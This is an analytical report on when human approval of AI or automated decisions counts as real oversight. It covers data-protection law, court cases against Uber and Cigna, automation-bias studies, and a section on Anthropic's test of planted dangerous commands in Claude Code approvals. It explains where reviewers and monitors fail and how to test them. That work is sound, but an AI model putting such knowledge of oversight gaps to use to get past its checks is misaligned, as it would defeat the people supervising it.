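The objection does not arise where the law gives an official no discretion to fetter. For example, an Act may require the agency to pay a pension to everyone who has reached a certain age and paid enough contributions. A program that pays on time is then better than an official who might forget or might favour people who complain.

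Rules can also be fairer where the law does call for some judgement. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the United States Supreme Court upheld a table that the government used in disability claims. Officials first assessed each claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. The table then determined whether suitable jobs existed for someone with that combination. Previously, vocational experts had testified about the jobs in each case, and similar claimants could get different answers. The Court reasoned that the availability of jobs was a general question that did not need a fresh answer for every claimant.

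The case for a fixed rule is strongest where people can establish the relevant facts reliably, unusual circumstances seldom matter, and officials' judgements would otherwise vary for bad reasons. For example, an officer may treat a claimant worse than the rule prescribes because a colleague's note called her "difficult". But the rule will be unfair to someone whose unusual circumstances its drafters did not foresee. An agency can reduce that risk by having the rules engine grant benefits automatically when the conditions are met and send every proposed refusal or suspension to an officer with the power to make an exception.

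## When a human approval counts as a decision

The benefits agency's payment system can check for a click to confirm that an officer approved a suspension, but the click proves only that someone with an officer's login agreed. If that person never considered the case, the agent's recommendation took effect without anyone judging it, and the agency's approval requirement achieved nothing.

A human approval counts as a decision only if the reviewer has authority, information beyond the model's output, competence, time, and the freedom to disagree without reprisal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Much of its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about reviewers, including that they have the authority to decide. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision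 making systems* (2025) summarises the EDPS's remedies, which include access to all the necessary information and the ability to act independently without fear of repercussions.

### Testing the officer's 40 seconds

Authority is the easiest condition to check on paper. The agency's rule makes suspension depend on an officer's approval, so the officer can refuse. But a person can have formal authority without controlling the decision, as with the NEH chairman, whose signature DOGE staff typed on their own notices. Some reviewers lack even formal authority. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS points out that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A forum could test the officer's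 authority by looking for cases in which an officer refused a suspension and checking whether the payments continued.

The officer also needs evidence that did not come from the model. The agent's report gives an amount, a score and a rule, and the case for suspension depends on the assumption that the deposit was income. The report does not mention the loan, so the officer would need the claimant's correspondence, the payer's name or a way to ask her to find out about it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends displaying a confidence score and a plain-language summary of the reasoning. These would help the officer judge how far to trust the score, but neither would reveal the friend's loan.

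A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the tool. An officer may know benefits law well and still treat a score of 0.81 as a fact, or permission to suspend as an obligation. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on the system's known failures and revising the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, or about 160 words in 40 seconds. The officer could have read the agent's report in that time, but not the claimant's file. The time needed also depends on which way the officer decides. An officer may need only ten seconds to see that nobody has asked the claimant about the deposit and refuse the suspension for that reason. Approving it responsibly takes longer, because the officer must have grounds for believing that the money was income.

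The logged time can understate or overstate how long an officer spent reviewing a file. The officer may have studied it that morning and reopened it only to approve, or may have left it open while doing something else. A single 40-second approval is therefore weak evidence that the officer didn't read the file. But if an officer's approvals typically take 40 seconds and the files run to 20 pages, it is hard to believe that the officer reads them. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews.

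Finally, the officer must be free to disagree. In the earlier example, refusing took so much longer than approving that the officer had time to refuse only one of 60 suspensions. EDPS notes that officers may also fear overriding a system that later turns out to have been right. An officer can blame the model for wrongly approving a suspension but has nobody else to blame for wrongly refusing one. To counter this, EDPS proposes writing the power to override into the reviewer's task description, and letting reviewers halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault.

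These facts suggest that the officer had the authority and perhaps the competence to decide, but did not have the information or time to establish whether the deposit was income. At most, the officer decided that the rule allowed a suspension, and nobody decided that the claimant had hidden income.

Meeting all five conditions would not guarantee a decision either. An officer with a full file and plenty of time can still approve without looking, while an experienced officer can make a real decision in seconds by spotting the one detail that matters. An approval is a decision if the officer would have acted differently had the file been different. An officer who would have approved the suspension even with the friend's letter on the screen was not judging the file.

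### What the reviewer is there to do

Organisations often add a reviewer without deciding what the reviewer is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price define a human in the loop as a person involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They distinguish nine roles for that person: correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, supplying reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing liability, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving a human job, and helping others use the system.

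These roles need different resources. An officer whose job is to correct the model needs evidence and time, while one who is there to slow the process down needs only a mandatory delay. Protecting the claimant's dignity means listening to her, which the officer in the invented case never did. An officer who is there to bear liability only has to be named, so an agency can fill that role without giving the officer evidence or time, and then tell the public that it has a safeguard against errors.

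The roles can also conflict. An officer who must both review suspensions and explain them to angry claimants may get used to defending the model and stop questioning it. If managers want the officer both to slow the process down and to clear a backlog, the officer will probably prioritize the backlog. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want a person to fill and provide the conditions for it.

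Combining a person and a machine does not automatically get the best from each. EDPS quotes Crootof and colleagues' warning that hybrid systems can "foster the worst of both worlds". A slow reviewer can hold up a fast program, a biased reviewer can make its results less consistent, and a fast, inflexible program can leave the reviewer unable to make an informed choice. EDPS adds that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use. Hiring more officers to catch errors would therefore not justify the benefits agency's use of a model whose flags are wrong 73 per cent of the time.

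### Four legal tests

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading, under which any human participation would take a decision outside the article. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law, the authorities require the intervention to be more than symbolic and to come from someone authorised and competent to change the decision. Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automated profiles without influencing the result.

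The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tried to make this more concrete. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on those guidelines, research and the small number of court decisions. The AP published the final version in July 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. An officer who looked only at the agent's report would not meet that standard. Even a careful officer's review may come too late, because under the *SCHUFA* ruling a score can itself be the decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it.

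Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these rules. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things the person should do or have:

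- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human review of every decision about a person, so occasional spot-checks are not enough. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement in its decisions. But a manager who reviews clocking-in records and then chooses to issue a warning for lateness has made a human decision, even though software flagged the employee. This guidance is a consultation draft dated 31 March 2026, so its wording may change.

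The ICO also distinguishes evaluating a person from applying a simple rule. If a business decides not to accept a certain type of payment card, the program that rejects those cards makes no decision, because a person made it in advance. The suspension rule in the invented case has a fixed threshold of 2,000, but under version 7 the engine could apply it only after a model had evaluated the claimant's deposit. The agency therefore could not treat the result as the application of a simple rule that its legal team had settled beforehand.

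California's privacy regulations, finalised in September 2025, have a shorter test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Technology falls outside that description if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A California lender whose staff read only the model's output would fail the second of these conditions. The regulations apply to businesses, not government bodies, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

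DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes human oversight as a central requirement of the EU's AI Act for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for assessing benefits, credit and job applications. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

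Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed these duties. For systems used in listed areas such as benefits and recruitment, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions continue to apply.

| Test | What the person must have or do | Effect of real human involvement |
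|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, and European guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; consider the relevant data; actually influence the result | The prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, and ICO's draft guidance | Training, discretion and authority; review each decision before it takes effect | The special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
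| California's privacy regulations | Understand the output; analyse it with other relevant information; have authority to change the decision | The rules on notice, opting out and access to information about the technology do not apply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system; have competence, authority and support | The system's other duties still apply |

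None of the four sets a minimum time, and only some require reviewers to use their powers. Article 14 mainly concerns what the system enables a person to do. A provider could satisfy it with a clear display and a working stop button, even if the officer never touched the button. Under the GDPR guidelines, the same officer's approvals could count as solely automated decisions because the officer had no actual influence on the results. Buying a compliant system therefore does not prove that an agency's officers decide cases.

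### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers asked Dutch judges to apply the GDPR test after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. According to Uber, two employees of its risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings.

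The district court accepted that account in 2021, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the drivers. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the main gap in Uber's case was that the company had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

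Other details made the reviews look superficial. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts that Uber's own privacy statement described these deactivations as automated, and that the messages to drivers named no specific conduct. The reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, quotes the judges' finding that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. The judges concluded that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

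The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the judges considered it sufficiently plausible that a person had actually intervened. He had also received more information about the conduct behind the decision.

The judges ruled against Uber because it had failed to show what the two employees did with the other drivers' files. They did not establish that the employees had ignored those files. A company that had kept notes of its reviewers' reasons might have won with the same staff and the same protocols. The interview is also weaker evidence than the ruling suggests, because a company could imitate it with a scripted call from someone who has no power to change the outcome. A better sign would be that the company sometimes dropped the accusation after an interview.

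### Drivers whom nobody reviewed

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over a different group of decisions, which were deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked with the AP on the case, lists them as temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about them.

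The fine is consistent with the 2023 ruling. The four drivers in Amsterdam had permanently lost their accounts for fraud, and Uber said its risk team took part in that type of case. In the AP's cases, the AP found that software had acted alone, so there was no human review whose quality could be questioned.

Uber disputes part of this. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, even for low ratings (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other grounds for deactivation, and drivers whom the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. Uber also said that it had discontinued the policies years ago (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch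 regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*).

Uber also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension. A chance to object afterwards may shorten the harm, but it does not involve a person in the original decision. The driver earned nothing through the app until someone reviewed the case.

The size of the fine reflects Uber's 2025 turnover of about 44.5 billion euros. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates the fine at about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and it is still contesting its two previous Dutch fines. In a collective claim described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber's automated setting of drivers' pay and allocation of rides also violate Article 22.

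The article may change before those cases end. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, a company could then decide by automated means alone even if a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments and had not been adopted when the AP announced the fine. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on it first.

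### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it. When they did not match, a doctor could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

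At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. No one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors did not judge whether each patient needed the test. The benefits officer spent more than 30 times as long on the claimant's case and still could not have read her file, so spending longer on each case would not by itself have turned the Cigna doctors' approvals into decisions.

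Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for routine tests, used simple code-matching instead of AI, and took place after treatment, and therefore denied no one care. Although a denial at that stage did not withhold treatment, it could leave the patient with the bill.

Cigna could also have argued that its doctors had decided in general that a certain test is unnecessary for a certain diagnosis, and that the software merely applied that decision. That may be a reasonable way to handle cheap routine tests. But it would make each denial a policy determination, and the people who wrote the list of diagnoses and tests would be accountable for it. A doctor's signature on each denial, however, suggests that the doctor considered the individual patient.

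A U.S. House committee asked Cigna for information in May 2023, and patients sued the company in federal court in California that July. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another competent health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and has forbidden insurers to leave that decision to an algorithm. The law will protect patients only if someone checks what these professionals do before they sign a denial.

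### A way out of the rules

Under the GDPR, the UK GDPR and California's regulations, an organisation has fewer duties if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. This is sensible, because without a limit like this the rules for automated decisions would cover managers who simply consult a spreadsheet. But a nominal review costs much less than a real one, and an outsider may be unable to tell the two apart.

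Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a month with a model's help. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 3,300 hours of staff time. If each review takes 40 seconds, the total is about 111 hours. A company that can pass off the short review as meaningful saves about 3,200 hours a month and avoids the duties that would apply if it admitted that the model decides.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations instead call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. The evidence does not establish this, because the organisations chose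 these labels themselves and the human involvement may not be meaningful.

According to the ICO, 55 per cent of AI applications in UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2 per cent of such uses were fully autonomous. The rest involved a person at some point. Whether the special rules applied to those uses depended on what the person did, which the figures do not cover.

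People affected by a decision can lose rights when it counts as human. In a related case on the same day as the deactivation ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about an automated decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally makes the final decision, and that the person affected needs an explanation just as much. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act now partly fills the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, including one that a person made.

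EDPS goes further and suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and put effective oversight in place. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the decisions but frequently followed the rating. They may have done so because they stopped thinking for themselves, or because the tool was often right. The presumption is useful because it makes the organisation produce evidence of which explanation is correct.

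The Amsterdam judges expected Uber to explain what its reviewers had contributed. Only the organisation, not the driver or claimant, can know what happened on a reviewer's screen. The ICO therefore tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. If courts treat a missing record as a sign that nobody was involved, organisations that save money by employing a nominal reviewer will take a much greater risk.

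## How people review model outputs, and how to measure it

An organisation that has to show what its reviewers contribute needs to know how people respond to model outputs. Psychologists studied this long before language models existed, mostly with pilots and control-room operators. They distinguish *omission errors*, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from *commission errors*, where a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. An officer who suspends a benefit on a model's advice, without reading the claimant's letter on file about the loan, makes a commission error.

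*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for the finding that automation bias persists even after people have been trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions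 helped the radiologists. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to bad advice than of how often it harms patients.

### Doctors and puzzle-solvers with a chatbot

Language models add a fluent explanation to the answer, and the person usually chooses whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this situation, run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

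Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If scores on the three cases without errors were unaffected, scores on the three flawed cases fell by about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that flawed recommendations still lowered scores among doctors who had taken it.

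*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduces the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The study used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. People with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, by 11.7 points on a 100-point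 scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 per cent overstates how far the chatbot changed people's answers, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer without help. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones.

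These figures also show why a sensible manager might tolerate surrender. Let *q* be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. Average accuracy with the chatbot is 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 45.8 scored without it once *q* is above about 0.36. If people kept relying on it to the same degree, a chatbot that was wrong most of the time could still raise the average score. But an organisation can't safely rely on people to catch the chatbot's mistakes, because they do worst on the puzzles it gets wrong.

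In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw explained that the study used a live assistant, which people could consult or ignore, because showing them a ready-made "AI answer" wouldn't reveal whether they seek its help. Many reviewers can't choose whether to see a model's output. The benefits officer sees the recommendation before anything else, so results from an optional chatbot may understate how often officers follow wrong advice.

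### Approving an AI agent's commands

Some of the largest samples come from software development. Claude Code is an Anthropic AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time.

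Most permission requests concern harmless commands, so attentive users could produce a 97 per cent approval rate. To test whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

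The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which is itself a model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the human would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

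Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The catch rate also has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The testers were working in an artificial environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and people may take more care with their own work. Still, carelessness in an artificial setting can hardly explain why refusals fell by more than two-thirds during a session, and repetition probably wore the testers down.

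Anthropic found that 62 per cent of real users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Such a user's approval log would contain few refusals because the program would rarely have asked for approval.

### Reviewers who resisted wrong scores

People do not always defer to a model's output. Workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

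The county later discovered that a software fault had fed wrong inputs into some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15 per cent of the rest, so the hotline workers had good grounds for concern.

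Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases displayed as mandatory, but still investigated 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. Some of those investigations may have been right anyway, because a case that deserved a score of 17 could also merit a visit.

The workers may not have noticed any fault in the software. They had the caller's account and the county's full records, in which the relevant history was still correct, and they may have judged the case from those. The outcome for the family is the same whether the worker spotted a faulty score or had independent reasons to disregard it. The workers had not ignored the tool, since the share of truly high-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after it was introduced.

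De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a main reason for the result, along with the workers' experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They could not test either explanation because they were analysing past events. They also ask whether workers who joined later, and had never decided a case without a score, would do as well.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, also found little sign that doctors deferred to the chatbot. It compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the doctors would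 have treated a wrong assessment, because a doctor who copies a good assessment can write the same note as one who reaches it independently.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. In some places judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities.

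Doctors can fail to benefit from good advice without openly rejecting it. In a randomised trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources.

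A person can have good reason to depart from a score. A risk score estimates one thing, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and a judge may have to consider others. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about the hotline, where workers also had to consider recent investigations and what the caller had said. A researcher needs to know what a decision was supposed to achieve before calling an override an error. People disagree about what bail decisions should achieve, though the goal of a diagnosis is fairly clear.

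### Green's critique of human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that an official keep discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green first objects that all of these policies require something people mostly cannot do. Officials defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones and give extra weight to whatever factor the algorithm emphasises. Explanations of the output often fail to help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

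The second objection is that if reviewers do not catch errors, a policy that requires them gives the public false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool that it would otherwise have had to defend or abandon, and point to the reviewer when someone complains. Green applies this to the common advice that officials should override a model regularly. If an agency distrusts a model enough to want frequent overrides, it should improve the model or stop using it. If the model leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the model.

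Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and does not conclude that machines should decide alone. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its planned form of human review works. It could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

One reply is that Green generalises from badly designed reviews. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions under which oversight can succeed, and these resemble the conditions in the EU's AI Act. On this view, the testers approved dangerous commands because they faced dozens of routine requests, and the Allegheny workers show that people can review well when they have good information.

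Another reply is that Green's criticism is aimed at a reviewer who judges each output as it appears, and oversight can be organised in other ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a deliberate layer of control that an organisation may distribute across several people, levels and even other organisations. An analyst who samples closed cases can discover that 73 per cent of the agency's flags are wrong, while an officer who sees one suspension at a time cannot. Under this framework, oversight cannot address every risk and should be part of a larger system for managing them.

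These replies weaken Green's claim about what people can do but support the proposed remedy. If oversight works only under certain conditions, an agency has to test its reviewers rather than assume those conditions hold in its own office. The most convenient statistic for such a test is close to useless.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Organisations can easily calculate how often reviewers agree with a model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and three people each review all 1,000.

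| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations reversed | Right recommendations reversed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and catches most errors | 18 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.2% |
| Reverses 18 recommendations at random | probably 0 or 1 | probably 17 or 18 | 98.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer have identical override rates. The reviewer who approves everything has a rate within two percentage points of theirs, and does less damage than the random reviewer. An outsider could learn almost nothing from agreement rates alone about who had read the files.

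Some guidance nevertheless treats very high agreement as a warning sign. Green notes that European data protection authorities and Britain's ICO have suggested that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. A careful reviewer of an accurate model would look suspicious under such a rule, and could look better by reversing a few correct recommendations. A target for staying close to the model, like naviHealth's, distorts the agreement rate upward.

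A reviewer's rate of agreement with the model is more informative when the model's accuracy changes. If the model's error rate rose from 2 to 10 per cent, a reviewer who still caught nine errors in ten would agree with it only 91 per cent of the time. A reviewer whose agreement stayed at 98 per cent would be missing most of the new errors. To make this comparison, the organisation needs a separate measure of the model's accuracy, for example from a thorough check of a random sample of cases.

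### Planting errors

An organisation can learn more by planting known errors among ordinary cases, as Anthropic's vendor did. The benefits agency could take closed cases in which claimants had proved that a deposit was a loan, restore each file to its state before the proof arrived, and attach a recommendation to suspend. It would mix these with cases in which suspension was justified. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that officers reverse, and the false reversal rate is the share of justified suspensions that they reverse. The agency needs both rates because an officer who refused every suspension would catch every planted error but also reverse every justified suspension.

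The number of planted errors limits what the agency can conclude. An officer who catches eight of ten might have a true catch rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the officer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. Few agencies could show each officer 100 false cases without wasting much working time, so it is usually better to pool the results for a whole office. Pooling also makes sense because, if nearly every officer misses the same planted error, the likely cause is the screen, the workload or the information in the file, and disciplining one officer will not fix that.

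Officers may become unusually alert if planted errors are frequent. In the mammogram experiment, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command. A test meant to predict everyday performance should include errors about as often as they occur in real work. The agency can tell officers that it plants errors without identifying the cases, and it must make sure that approving one never stops a real payment.

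Planted errors also have to resemble the model's own mistakes. The agency can copy errors it has already found, but an officer who has learned to look for loans may still miss a deposit that came from selling a car. The catch rate therefore applies only to known kinds of error and is probably an upper limit for other kinds.

### Recording a judgement before showing the output

Another method is to ask the reviewer for a judgement before showing them the model's output. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a teaching exercise in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. The second rankings were more accurate. A teacher can also compare the two rankings to see which students abandoned a correct diagnosis.

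Suppose a benefits officer reads 100 files and would write to the claimant in 70 cases and suspend benefits in 30. The officer then sees the model's recommendations and suspends benefits in 90, so the recommendations changed 60 decisions. The changes may be improvements if the recommendations contained evidence that the officer had overlooked. If they contained only a score, the officer should be able to explain why the score outweighed the file. An approval log would record the 90 suspensions but not the officer's initial judgments.

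The early judgement takes time, because the officer has to study the file without the model's summary. Officers can also end up defending their first answer out of pride and disregarding a correct recommendation. An agency could limit both problems by asking for early judgements only in a random sample of cases. Officers should not know beforehand which cases are in the sample, or they may read those files with special care. The software could select a case when the officer opens it, but the officer would then know it was in the sample and might still read it with special care.

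### Time per case

Review time is the easiest test to run because software logs it automatically. A single short review, like the officer's 40-second one, proves little, but patterns across cases can be informative. Someone who reads the files should take longer over 20 pages than over two, and longer still when the documents conflict. If an officer spends 40 seconds on every case regardless of its length, the file is probably not affecting the decision.

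Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse as a session went on, so an agency should also compare early and late cases instead of averaging over the day. Review times are easier to interpret alongside catch rates. A high catch rate suggests that an officer with short review times is efficient. If officers review cases for a long time and still miss most errors, that suggests the files lack the information needed to find them.

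### How much of the outcome depends on the reviewer

Planted errors measure how well people review. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) instead ask how much a person's choices affect what the whole system does. They call this share the person's causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral and legal responsibility.

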